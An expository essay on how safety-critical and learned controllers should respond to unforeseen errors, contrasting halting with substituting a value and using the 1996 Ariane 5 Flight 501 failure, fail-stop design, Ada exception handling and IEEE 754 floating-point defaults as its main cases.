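# Halt or Substitute a Safe Value: Failure Defaults for Safety-Critical and Learned Controllers, from the 1996 Cluster Launch Onward

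## The 1996 Cluster launch failure and what a failure default is

A failure default is the response that engineers give a control system in advance for conditions they did not foresee. A computer that steers a rocket or a car sends a new command many times a second, so when one of its calculations goes wrong, the next command is due within milliseconds, too soon for a person to step in. Sending no command is also a response, because the nozzle or brake will then do whatever it does without one. So engineers have to choose the response beforehand, and they have mostly chosen one of three: the computer stops, it replaces the bad value with a prepared one and continues, or a simpler system takes over.

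The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, which destroyed the European Space Agency's four Cluster satellites. A number grew too large for the space programmers had allotted to it, in a routine that was no longer needed. The two computers that measured the rocket's orientation both shut down in response, as their specification required. Engineers have cited the flight ever since, usually to argue against shutting down after a fault.

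### The basic terms

A controller reads sensors and issues commands to motors, brakes, valves or other actuators. A thermostat that switches a boiler is a simple example. Engineers usually write the rule that turns readings into commands, but in a learned controller, training on data produces the rule, usually as a neural network. *LeLaR* (2025) presents a learned controller that turns a small satellite, InnoCube, to point in a chosen direction, a job close to that of Ariane's computers. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves through trial and reward, and then ran it in orbit. The first test took place during a satellite pass on 30 October 2025, according to *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself*.

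An exception is an event in a computation for which no single result suits every use. This definition closely follows the wording of IEEE (2019), the current edition of the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractions. For example, a controller might estimate the time until a car reaches the vehicle ahead by dividing the gap by the closing speed. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the division has no ordinary answer.

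The GNU C Library manual describes two things that can happen next. By default, the processor records the exception as a flag in a status word, returns a standard value and lets the program continue. The program can check the flag later if it was written to do so. In the car, the standard value is infinity, which happens to be a good answer because two vehicles at equal speed never meet. If the gap has shrunk to zero as well, the program divides zero by zero and gets NaN, "Not a Number", which most later operations pass on. The alternative is a trap, a jump out of the normal flow of the program. Under the GNU library, the program then receives a signal that terminates it unless the programmer has arranged something else.

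To halt is to stop the computation, or the unit running it, on detecting an error. To substitute is to replace a failed result with another value and continue. The car's program halts if it traps and has no code to handle the trap, and it substitutes if it takes infinity as the result and continues. A trap does not have to end in a halt, because the jump can lead to a few lines of code that repair the error and resume the computation. Much of the argument over Ariane concerns this possibility.

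The last term, safe state, means a condition of the whole physical system in which the risk of harm is acceptable. A train standing still with its brakes on is in a safe state. The term describes the train, not its computer. Stopping the computer stops the train if engineers have built the brakes to close whenever the computer's signal disappears, but stopping a rocket's computer in flight does not bring the rocket to a safe state.

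### The flight

The fullest account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), which nine specialists led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions completed in about five weeks. Ariane 5 measured its attitude (the direction it pointed) and its movement with an inertial reference unit, a box of laser gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The unit sent its figures over a data bus to the on-board computer, which ran the flight program and swivelled the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a "hot" stand-by so that the on-board computer could switch over at once if the active unit failed.

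Before a launch, each unit has to align itself. It finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, assuming that the launcher is standing still in a known place. After liftoff that assumption is false and the results mean nothing. On Ariane 5, the alignment software was nevertheless set to keep running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode. They entered it three seconds before main engine ignition, so the software would have switched itself off 47 seconds after ignition.

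Lift-off came at 7.5 seconds on the timeline in ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), and the next half-minute of flight was normal. During that time, the alignment software was calculating a quantity called horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program held the value as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. As the rocket gained horizontal speed, the value passed the upper limit, and the conversion raised an exception called an Operand Error.

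The stand-by unit stopped first, 36.7 seconds after ignition. About 0.05 seconds later, the same error in the same line of code stopped the active unit. The on-board computer received data in 72-millisecond cycles. When it registered the active unit's failure, it could not switch to the stand-by, which had stopped during the previous cycle.

The active unit's last transmission, sent when it failed, was a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer used as flight data. As attitude data, the bits indicated a large deviation that had not occurred, so the flight program commanded a large correction and the nozzles swung to their limits. According to ESA, the rocket was then travelling at 857 kilometres an hour at a height of 3,500 metres. It turned more than 20 degrees out of line with the oncoming air, and the aerodynamic load pulled the boosters away from the main stage. The links between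 them broke, which triggered the self-destruct system at 39 seconds, a little over two seconds after the first shutdown.

The cause of the accident is unusually well documented. Search teams recovered both units from the mangrove swamp and savanna east of the launch pad, and the Inquiry Board read the circumstances of the failure from the units' memories. The source code was consistent with this account, and simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The self-destruct system worked, and *Ariane-5*, de Dalmau and Gigou's 1997 article for ESA's bulletin, reported that the wreckage fell well within the impact zone that the flight safety team had computed. Most of the four Cluster satellites were recovered in pieces, none of them fit to fly. ESA had the satellites rebuilt, according to ESA's *The Cluster-II Mission Rising from the Ashes* (2000), and the replacements flew in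 2000. The last of them burned up over the South Pacific on 1 September 2026, according to the Royal Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy's *Cluster’s final dance* (2026).

### Why nothing guarded the conversion

The alignment software was still running in flight because of a feature carried over from Ariane 4, the previous rocket. An Ariane 4 countdown could stop between 9 and 5 seconds before ignition, and a normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more, long enough to miss a short launch window. Keeping the alignment running for 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control, after which the countdown could restart quickly. Launch crews used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it. The project kept it for commonality, and the Inquiry Board presumed the reason was that changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed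 unwise.

There is some evidence that the calculation that overflowed was already obsolete before Ariane 5 existed. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), drawing on a later paper by Board member Colin O'Halloran, reports that the original Ariane 4 units used mechanical gyroscopes and that engineers later rebuilt the system around laser gyroscopes, rewriting its functions in Ada. As far as anyone could tell, the calculation made sense only for the mechanical version. Ladkin concluded that the accident involved the reuse of old requirements, not of software. This goes too far if the Board is right that the Ariane 5 unit, including its software, was practically the same as one then flying on Ariane 4. The code for the mechanical version was gone, but both rockets used the Ada code that replaced it.

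The programmers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion to an integer might overflow. They guarded four and left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected. They told the Board they did this to save processor time, because the project had capped the computer's workload at 80% and each guard adds slightly to it. The engineers reasoned that the three unprotected variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. Nobody wrote the justification into the source code, where an outside reviewer might have found it.

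palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, a French article on software disasters, reproduced the lines in question. For vertical bias, the program first places the value in a roomier 32-bit integer and compares it with the limits. If it exceeds 32,767, the program stores 32,767. If it is below −32,768, the program stores −32,768. Only a value between the two goes through the ordinary conversion. For horizontal bias, the very next quantity in the listing, there is a single statement that converts the value straight to 16 bits. Two neighbouring variables in one routine therefore had opposite failure defaults. Had the vertical one overflowed, the unit would have substituted the nearest value it could represent, and nobody would ever have heard of it.

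On Ariane 4 the reasoning about margins was sound. The rocket's path in the first 40 seconds could not bring horizontal bias near the limit, and no Ariane 4 flight with this type of unit had suffered the failure. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data of any kind to check the unguarded variables. Worse, the partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. (How a design comes to rest on an assumption that nobody can see any more is a general problem, and Ariane is only one instance of it.)

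Testing could still have caught the error, but the supplier tested the units against a specification that did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so no test ran the alignment software through an Ariane 5 ascent. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights with real equipment in the loop. It originally planned to include the inertial units, fed with artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 it replaced them with a software simulation. Its engineers argued that the units had already been qualified separately, that the test electronics could not match the precision of real sensors, that real equipment cannot simulate its own failures, and that the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulator worked in steps of 6. The Board accepted all of these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision wrong, because such a test is meant to check whether the whole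 system can do its intended job. Simulations with the real units could have revealed the failure before launch.

### Three decisions, often told as one

Three largely unrelated decisions led to the loss of Ariane 5, and each had an alternative. Saying only that an overflow destroyed the rocket obscures the differences between them.

The first decision was to leave the conversion unchecked. The code for vertical bias already checked its conversion with two comparisons.

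The second was to have an out-of-range conversion raise an exception at all. A machine can instead store some value in the 16 bits, perhaps set a flag, and continue. Ada's rules on exceptions reflect good reasons to dislike this. Every 16-bit integer pattern represents an ordinary number, leaving none to mean "Not a Number", so a wrong value looks exactly like a right one. On this flight, however, the wrong value would have been in a routine whose output no longer mattered. That is why William Kahan, the chief designer of IEEE 754, could claim that the standard's default rule would have saved the rocket.

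The third decision was how to respond to an exception. The specification required the same steps for every exception: report the failure on the data bus, store the circumstances in memory that survives a loss of power, and shut the processor down.

A different choice at any one of these three points would probably have kept the rocket flying. De Dalmau and Gigou reported that flight control worked normally until the units failed at 36.7 seconds. By then the alignment software had been producing meaningless figures for some 29 seconds of flight without affecting the steering, and nothing suggests that one more would have affected it. An earlier decision let the alignment software run after lift-off, and a different choice there would probably also have kept the rocket flying.

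But the shutdown rule mattered more than the decision to leave horizontal bias unguarded. That decision was a misjudgement about a single variable, whereas the rule covered every exception in every routine of the unit, so an exception in even the least important code on board could deprive the rocket of its attitude data. The Inquiry Board likewise found that the overflow in itself did not cause the mission to fail, and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

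The shutdown was fatal because the inertial unit could not recover in flight. A unit of this kind tracks attitude by adding up every rotation since a known starting position, and it loses the running total when its processor stops. Getting a new starting position requires another alignment, which takes most of an hour on a stationary launcher. An alignment in flight would treat the rocket's own motion as sensor error, so a unit that restarted at 3,500 metres could not report a correct attitude.

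The Board traced this rule to a habit within the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, and the rule makes sense for those. Suppose a component breaks in one unit on one flight in a thousand. If the breakages are independent, both units fail together on one flight in a million, so a broken unit should shut down and let the healthy one take over. But a design error will affect two units with the same program on the same rocket at almost the same time, so the second unit adds no protection against it. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. The rule switched off what the Board described as "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board added that the supplier had only followed the specification.

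The way the units stopped was also flawed. A rule of this kind relies on the failed unit falling silent, or at least on the rest of the system recognising its last message as a failure report. The active unit reported its failure in a form that the on-board computer read as attitude data. A cleaner stop would not have saved the flight, though. The Board considered the loss of the mission inevitable once both units were out of action, because the rocket then had no correct attitude information from any source.

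Specialists have disagreed for years over what sort of mistake this was, in large part because they are analyzing different decisions. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview from Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld, collects the main positions. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that a different programming language would have prevented the accident by forcing programmers to deal explicitly with every possible exception. Their argument concerns the unchecked conversion. Ken Garlington replied that they had not shown a language would do this more reliably than other measures, such as inspection. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treated the accident as a system engineering failure with little connection to software as such, an analysis the overview calls compelling. His account fits the shutdown rule better, because the programmers correctly implemented the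 specification, which was wrong for a vehicle with no safe state in mid-air.

### "Best effort" data

The Board made fourteen recommendations, and the third, R3, directly concerns failure defaults. In it, the Board asked the programme not to allow any sensor "to stop sending best effort data". The Board had noted earlier that the computers in the two units could have continued to provide their best estimates of the attitude. In R6, listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it proposed "confining exceptions to tasks" wherever technically feasible, so that an error in the alignment software would end the alignment but leave the attitude calculation running. Both recommendations reflect the Board's view that engineers should consider software faulty until the best available methods have shown it to be correct, which reversed the Ariane programme's presumption.

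R3 is stronger than the accident required. The attitude data in both units were good when the processors stopped, so the best effort would have been the true value. In another failure, the attitude calculation itself might be faulty, and a sensor designed to follow R3 would keep sending figures of unknown quality to a computer that acts on them. Flight 501 gives some idea of the danger, because its nozzles swung in response to numbers that the computer wrongly treated as flight data.

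The programme still adopted the recommendation. Four days after the date of the report, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the inertial units would no longer shut down their processors on detecting a fault. De Dalmau and Gigou listed the changes, which engineers had coded for the next flight by the end of the year. Alignment would stop at lift-off, along with every other function not needed in flight. The processor would ignore underflows, in which a result is too small to represent accurately. Revised exception handling would avoid a shutdown, and if a processor shut down anyway, the unit would freeze its outputs at the last valid values.

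That last measure is a substitution, and it is reasonable for a moment or two because a rocket's attitude barely changes within a single 72-millisecond cycle. Over a minute of powered flight, the attitude changes a great deal, and if the reading were frozen, the on-board computer's corrections would appear to have no effect.

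## The case for halting on error

Engineers who prefer to halt on error mainly object that a frozen attitude reading looks exactly like a live one, so a flight computer will steer by either. Programmers write each line of code on the assumption that the earlier lines worked, so an impossible value means at least one assumption has already failed. Nobody knows at that moment which one it was, or how many other values the same mistake has spoiled, so a program that continues is computing with numbers of unknown quality. If the program stops instead, the rest of the system has to work without it. Engineers can prepare for that by fitting a spare, or a brake that closes by itself, but they cannot prepare for every possible wrong number.

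### Fail-stop processors and fail-fast programs

In *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), Schlichting and Schneider turned this preference into a design target. Their fail-stop processor halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects become visible. In *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), Schneider split the idea into three properties. The processor halts rather than make a wrong state change that other processors could see, the others can detect that it has halted, and they can still read its stable storage, the part of its memory that survives the failure. In a system with deadlines, halting would achieve little without the last two properties, because another processor has to take over the unfinished task. To do that, it must be able to detect that the first has stopped and read how far the work had got.

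By this standard, the inertial units on Flight 501 were poor fail-stop processors. The active unit's last output was wrong, and the on-board computer used it to steer. The unit saved a record of the failure to permanent memory, but not the running attitude that a successor would have needed.

As Schneider conceded, most real processors are not even good approximations of the ideal, so engineers have to combine several to approximate it. To tolerate one fault, Schneider's design uses two processors that run the same program and three that store its results. Each time the program saves a result, the storage processors compare the two requests. If the requests differ, or one is missing, they signal the program's processors to halt and set a mark that any other processor can read. The guarantee no longer holds if two faults occur. More hardware raises that number, but no finite amount removes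 the limit. The comparison detects a broken processor because its requests differ from those of a sound one. It cannot detect an error in the program itself, because two sound processors running the same faulty program will produce the same wrong answer.

Halts can also be hard to detect. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, pointed out that no one can detect them reliably in an asynchronous system, one with no limit on how long a message may take, because a stopped processor looks the same as a slow one. Controllers mostly avoid this problem because they run on a fixed schedule. Ariane's on-board computer was due to receive fresh data in every 72-millisecond cycle, so it could have treated a full cycle without data as a failure.

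Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, applied the same thinking to software in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). He called a module fail-fast if "either it does the right thing or stops". Such a module checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and at the first error it signals a failure and stops. Some modules fail without signalling, so each one also sends a regular message to show that it is still running, or resets a timer that raises an alarm when it runs out. Gray distinguished reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing on time. Halting provides only reliability. Availability comes from a spare, which can take over only after the first module has stopped.

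Tandem's own records, which covered more than 2,000 systems over seven months, suggest that halting on error works very well for hardware. Gray estimated that hardware in those systems broke about 50,000 times, and that fewer than one break in a thousand led to a double failure or an interruption of service. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that a machine built from unreliable parts would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for a century between failures. Gray thought that two copies were enough in practice because a module that stops cleanly does not make its neighbours fail.

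More surprisingly, spares also helped against bugs, even though the spare ran the same program. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems for the spooler, a program that queues output for printers. The spare carried on after all but one of every 132 software faults. Gray reasoned that testing removes most of the bugs that occur every time. The remaining bugs depend on a rare coincidence of timing or load, which has usually passed by the time the spare tries again. Gray called these Heisenbugs, and the repeatable kind Bohrbugs. This was Gray's only experiment on the question, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The retry also has to begin from a clean state. Gray warned that if two copies execute the same instructions in step, they will hit any programming bug together and fail in the same way.

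The overflow on Ariane 5 was a Bohrbug, a fault that recurs whenever the same conditions do, which Gray had warned about eleven years earlier. Both units ran the same program on the same motion, so both failed, and a retry would have failed too because the rocket would still have been moving too fast.

### What a second unit is worth

A small calculation shows what the Ariane engineers gained from their shutdown rule and where it failed. As before, suppose each unit breaks at random on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, so both break on one flight in 1,000,000. Suppose also that a broken unit always stops cleanly.

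Now add that both units run the same program, and that it contains a design fault which stops both of them on one flight in 10,000. The mission fails if either thing happens. Leaving out the tiny overlap between them, the chance of loss is

1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 = 101/1,000,000.

The shared fault has made a loss about a hundred times more likely. The same arithmetic gives the figures for other arrangements.

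| Arrangement | Losses per million flights |
|---|---|
| One unit, no design fault | 1,000 |
| Two units, no design fault | 1 |
| One unit with the design fault | 1,100 |
| Two units sharing the design fault | 101 |
| Three units sharing the design fault | 100 |

Adding a third unit prevents one loss in a million flights, and better components would prevent no more than that. Only work on the design fault, or on the response to it, can bring the number of losses much below 100.

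But the table also shows that the rule was rational. Even with the shared fault, the second unit cuts losses from 1,100 to 101, but only if the broken unit shuts down. If a broken active unit kept sending false attitude data and nothing else caught the error, the programme would lose about 1,000 rockets in a million flights, which is too many to accept in order to avoid 100 losses from design faults.

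The rule went wrong when it stopped the second unit as well. Of the 101 double failures in a million flights, 100 come from the design fault, so an engineer who knows only that both units have reported an error can be 99% sure that the hardware is sound. No spare is left to take over, and a rocket in flight gains nothing by switching off its last source of attitude data. It would have been better for a unit to stop only while the other was still working. Each unit would then need to detect whether the other had halted, which is one of Schneider's three properties. After the inquiry, ESA listed a review of how the launcher managed double failures among its corrective measures.

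All of this treats the design fault as a random event, which is a simplification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board remarked that software does not fail the way a mechanical system does. The overflow could not happen on an Ariane 4 trajectory but was certain on the Ariane 5 trajectory. The figure of one in 10,000 is therefore a measure of the designers' confidence that no such fault existed, which a long run of successful Ariane 4 flights could only have increased.

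### What Ada does when a check fails

The inertial units' software was written in Ada, which normally checks during execution that a converted number fits its new type and raises an exception if it does not. *Exception Handling*, a section of the 1983 Ada manual, defines what happens next. The program abandons the statements it was executing and transfers control to a handler, code that responds to the exception. If the current routine has no handler, the exception occurs again in the calling routine, at the point of the call, and keeps passing upward until it reaches a handler. If it passes out of the main program, the program ends.

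The two functions below are illustrations, not Ariane code. Both convert a floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, and the first has no handler.

```ada
function To_16_Bit (X : Long_Float) return Integer_16 is
begin
   return Integer_16 (X);
end To_16_Bit;
```

```ada
function To_16_Bit (X : Long_Float) return Integer_16 is
begin
   return Integer_16 (X);
exception
   when Constraint_Error =>
      if X > 0.0 then
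         return Integer_16'Last;    -- 32,767
      else
         return Integer_16'First;   -- -32,768
      end if;
end To_16_Bit;
```

Given the value 40,000, the first version passes an exception up to its caller. The second returns 32,767, and the caller gets no sign of the overflow. In its current edition, the Ada Reference Manual's *Exception Handling* states that the handler's statements replace the ones the program abandoned, so the program does not go back to finish the line that failed. A programmer who wants a long calculation to continue after an exception therefore has to put a handler close to the line that might raise it.

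Substitution is as much a part of Ada as halting. The first example in the 1983 rules is a factorial function whose handler returns the largest safe floating-point number on overflow. Each remaining multiplication then overflows too, and the handler returns the same number again, so the function returns that number and the program is not abandoned.

The 1983 Ada manual did not define what happens after an unhandled exception ends the main program, so on a flight computer the system's designers had to decide. Under the current rules, given in the annotated manual on the Ada Resource Association's site, the whole partition terminates abnormally, and for most systems the partition is the entire program.

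An Ada program can contain several tasks, which run side by side. An unhandled exception in the body of a task ends only that task. So if the alignment routine had been its own task, and nobody had ordered a shutdown, Ada's default would have confined the exception as the Inquiry Board later recommended.

The drawback is that, by default, the task ends without notice. AdaCore, which supplies Ada tools, explains in *Dealing with Silent Task Termination* that the standard requires no announcement and that most compiler vendors provide none. A programmer who wants the failure reported to the rest of the program has to arrange it. AdaCore suggests a handler that reports the failure just before the task ends, or a procedure that Ada's run-time library calls whenever a task ends. An outer loop can instead restart the task, but this usually returns it to its initial state, which the rest of the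 task's code has to handle.

### Whether the language was at fault

Critics have often blamed Ada for the loss of the rocket, arguing that the language aborts a program when a check fails. In this account, nobody had written a handler, so the exception propagated to the top level and crashed the software. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) gave the same account in *Design by Contract* but did not blame Ada.

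Investigators found the circumstances of the failure in the unit's permanent memory, where an Ada program does not store them by default. Somebody had written code to do so, because the specification required the unit to store them and shut down after any exception. Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, also pointed out in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (1997) that a handler did run and that it followed the specification. Any language that detected the overflow would have led to the same shutdown under that specification, and in Ada a handler of three or four lines could have prevented it.

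By then, Ada engineers had been defending the language for a year, mostly in a newsgroup. In *Re: Ariane 5 - not an exception?*, Robert Eachus (1996) was responding to a correspondent who thought that an experienced programmer in PL/I, an older language, would have challenged the shutdown rule and had it changed. Eachus wrote that experienced Ada programmers had challenged it, but management had rejected the change at every level. The Inquiry Board reported no such request, so this claim rests on Eachus's word alone.

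Eachus also argued that the response to the exception hardly mattered. In Eachus's example, Boeing moves the flight software from one 747 model to the next without reviewing its requirements, and the software then rejects a correct figure for the aircraft's centre of balance. Eachus thought the aircraft would crash whether the software substituted a maximum, reused the last acceptable value or shut down, and that the cause would be the unreviewed reuse.

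The comparison fails because an aircraft needs its centre of balance, whereas Ariane 5 had no use for horizontal bias after lift-off. Either substitution would have kept the rocket flying. Eachus (2003), in *Re: Ariane5 FAQ*, called the failure to check the unit against Ariane 5's requirements the "major and sole cause" of the disaster. A proper review would have saved this flight, but the Board was right to also count the specification of exception handling among the contributing causes, because failure defaults exist for the errors that reviews miss.

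Marin Condic, an engineer who worked on control systems, made a better complaint against Ada without blaming it for the loss of the rocket. Condic argued that control work would benefit far more from saturating arithmetic, which stays at the largest or smallest value the format can hold and carries on, and that Ada had no predefined types for it. Eachus (1996), in *Re: Ariane 5 failure*, replied that Ada already permitted this, since a compiler could let floating-point overflows return NaNs without raising an exception, and the 1995 manual allowed vendors to add saturating types. Dewar (1996), in *Re: Ariane 5 failure*, thought that predefined saturating integers would be overkill and that programmers who wanted saturation should write their own operators.

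Neither reply fully answers the complaint. NaNs would not have helped with a 16-bit integer, which has no spare bit pattern for one, and giving vendors permission helps only if they use it. Dewar's advice was sound, and Ariane's programmers had done something very similar by hand for vertical bias. But they did it only where they expected an overflow. The default applied everywhere else, and a default matters most when nobody expects the overflow. Ada deserves a small share of the blame for this, but only a small one, because with a different specification the exception need not have stopped the processor.

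Jézéquel and Meyer instead found it unacceptable that the engineers had reused a routine without a precise statement of what it required. They cleared Ada's exception mechanism, the design, the implementation, the testing and the management, although others have summarised them as wanting a language that forces programmers to deal with every exception. Meyer's method, design by contract, attaches precise statements of this kind to the code. A precondition states what a routine requires of its caller, a postcondition what it delivers in return, and an invariant what stays true throughout. In Eiffel, the language Meyer designed, the conversion routine would have carried a precondition that horizontal bias must not exceed a named maximum.

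Jézéquel and Meyer concluded that contracts would probably have prevented the crash, and they described three ways this could have happened. The compiler could have turned the precondition into a check during testing. The check could have stayed on in flight, although they doubted that the limited processor would have allowed it. They put most weight on documentation, since a competent quality team would have compared every call with every precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 violated this one.

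Garlington objected to each of these routes. Documentation would have helped only if someone had written a correct precondition for an overflow that the team considered nearly impossible. Jézéquel and Meyer's own precondition has an upper limit but no lower one, so it would admit a large negative value that also overflows. Reviewers would then have had to pick the precondition out of a great many and compare it with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. Testing would also have needed that trajectory, because Ariane 4 data satisfied the precondition. A full test of the unit with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault even without contracts.

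Garlington's main objection to leaving checks on in flight, and the most relevant one here, was that Jézéquel and Meyer had not discussed what the software should do when a check fails. A failed precondition raises an exception, and on Ariane every exception shut the processor down, so the rocket would have been lost at the same moment even with the contract in place. Design by contract is a way of finding faults before the flight, as an alternative to reviews and tests, but it does not supply a failure default. Garlington said that Ada's exceptions were open to the same criticisms in real-time safety-critical systems.

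Meyer (1997), in *Re: Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)*, replied that he had little to add to what had already appeared. Garlington answered under the same title that none of the method's supporters had mentioned any experience building such systems. That may have been true, but it is not an argument against preconditions.

The contract argument has a stronger form. In *The Ariane 5 explosion as seen by a software engineer*, Baber (2002) derived the precondition using a standard rule for proving programs correct. For the statement y := int(x) to leave a valid 16-bit integer in y, int(x) must lie in the 16-bit range, so x must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. The rule gives both limits regardless of what the programmer expects. Working back through the earlier calculations then turns this requirement into a limit on the inputs, in this case the rocket's horizontal velocity. Unlike a review,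 a proof cannot be completed until someone looks up the trajectory and supplies the velocity figure. Even so, a proof completed for Ariane 4 would have relied on Ariane 4's figure, and someone would still have had to revisit it for the new rocket.

### What halting asks of a learned controller

Gray's rule applies almost unchanged to a learned controller. In every cycle, software around the network checks that the sensor readings have arrived, are recent and are within their possible range. It also checks that the calculation contains no NaN or infinity, that the actuator can carry out the command, and that the command is ready before the deadline. If any check fails, the software cuts off the network's output and signals a failure, without trying to repair the command. Some other component, such as a brake, a simpler controller or a person, then has to make the system safe.

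A neural network seldom fails such checks. It is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so it produces an ordinary number for almost any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. A false assumption raised an exception on Ariane, but in a network it usually produces a command that looks as good as any other. For example, a steering angle of four degrees is a valid output even when the road bends the other way. Engineers who want a learned controller to be fail-stop therefore have to define what counts as a failure and test for it from outside the network, and the controller will halt only for the failures they thought to define.

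Stricter checks catch more errors, but they also stop the controller more often when nothing is wrong. Gray acknowledged that fail-fast modules could make a system reliable but unavailable if they were "stopping all the time". Gray's answer was a spare that takes over within milliseconds. For a learned controller, the spare cannot be a second copy of the same network, because given the same inputs it would make the same errors, as Ariane's two units did. Retrying is no better, because the network will normally repeat a bad command until its inputs change.

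A learned controller can in one respect be easier to stop than an inertial unit, because many networks keep no memory from one cycle to the next and so lose nothing in a restart. Others carry an internal state forward and lose it when they stop, as Ariane's inertial units lost their attitude data. Either way, the component that takes over must already be running with current sensor data when the network halts. A car at 30 metres a second travels three metres in every tenth of a second the handover takes.

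## The case for substituting a value and continuing

A program that continues after an error needs no handover, because the same computer sends the next command on time. That command may rest on a made-up number, but engineers who favour this response accept the risk. They argue that most exceptions are harmless or occur in calculations that hardly matter, so a well-chosen substitute does less damage than losing everything else the program was doing. William Kahan has argued this at greatest length, and floating-point arithmetic on nearly every computer substitutes a value and continues by default.

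### The IEEE 754 default

In *How Java’s Floating-Point Hurts Everyone Everywhere*, Kahan and Darcy (1998) explain that, under the standard's default response to an exception, the processor raises a flag for that kind of exception, delivers a preset value and resumes the program. The flag stays up until the program lowers it, so the program can run thousands of operations and check the flag once at the end.

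| Exception | Example (64-bit format) | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | 0/0, ∞ − ∞, √−1 | NaN, or a huge integer if a conversion to an integer overflows |
| Division by zero | 3/0 | Infinity, with the appropriate sign |
| Overflow | 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ | Infinity, or the largest finite number under some rounding settings |
| Underflow | 10⁻¹⁶⁰ × 10⁻¹⁶⁰ | The nearest tiny number available, with fewer accurate digits |
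| Inexact | 1/3 | The rounded result |

Infinity can be a good substitute for the result of a division by zero, because later steps often turn it back into a correct finite answer. For example, two resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of 1/(1/R₁ + 1/R₂). If R₁ is zero, 1/R₁ gives infinity, adding 1/R₂ still gives infinity, and dividing 1 by infinity gives zero. The program thus gets the correct resistance for a short circuit without any code for that special case.

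Kahan (1997), in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, gives a harder example, a differential equation whose solution passes through infinity seven times between t = 0 and t = 10. Common step-by-step methods fail on it, ending with huge positive numbers or overflows. Kahan's formula reaches the correct value of about −7.53, even if one of its steps divides by zero.

NaN is also useful, mainly in searches. A program solving an equation may try a guess where the equation is undefined. If the result is NaN, the program can move back towards an earlier guess and try again, whereas a trap that aborts the program would end the search.

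A programmer could avoid exceptions by testing every operand in advance, but the tests slow the program. In an eigenvalue program that Kahan describes, they reduce the speed by at least 25%. They also fill the code with branches, and Kahan and Darcy argue that programmers make mistakes in branches and lose control of the program anyway. Writing a handler for every possible trap has the same problem.

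### Choosing the substitute in advance

NaN and infinity are general-purpose values, and a programmer who knows what a calculation is for can often choose a better one. The program can compute that value beforehand for the processor to use if a particular exception occurs, a technique Kahan calls presubstitution.

Kahan's example is the expression sin(xy)/x. When x is zero, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the default result is NaN. But as x shrinks towards zero, sin(xy) gets closer to xy, so the quotient approaches y. The programmer presubstitutes y for the result of 0/0, and the expression is then right for every x without a test or a branch.

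The same method would help the car that estimates the time to a collision by dividing its gap by its closing speed. If both are zero, the cars are already touching, so a sensible programmer would presubstitute zero seconds for 0/0.

Kahan points out that presubstitution cannot solve every problem, because it acts only when an exception occurs. For example, (sin x − sin y)/(x − y) approaches cos x as y approaches x, so presubstituting cos x for 0/0 handles the case where x and y are equal. When they are merely very close, no exception occurs, and rounding errors spoil the answer. For two angles near 1 radian that differ by 10⁻¹⁵, rounding can make the quotient wrong by about a fifth. Kahan's remedy is to rewrite the expression as cos((x+y)/2) × sin(d)/d, where d is half the difference between x and y, and to presubstitute 1 for sin(d)/d when d is zero. The programmer therefore has to understand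 how the expression behaves near the exception as well as at it.

In 1997, Kahan proposed a short menu of responses that included aborting, pausing for a debugger, and presubstitution. The current edition of IEEE 754 describes a similar scheme, called alternate exception handling. A programmer could attach an instruction to a block of code to substitute a given value, either as it stands or with a sign computed from the operands. Other instructions would abandon the block, either immediately or after it finishes. The standard only recommends these features to language designers, and few languages offer them, so most programmers who want a different substitute have to write the test themselves.

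### Four results for one conversion

The number that the Ariane 5 software tried to convert was too large for a 16-bit signed integer, as 40,000 would be. The result of converting such a number depends on the rule that the hardware and programming language apply.

| Rule | Stored result | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | None | The program jumps to a handler, or stops if it has none |
| Wrap-around | −25,536 | None |
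| Saturation | 32,767 | None, unless the programmer adds one |
| IEEE 754 default | Some integer, depending on the processor | The "invalid" flag |

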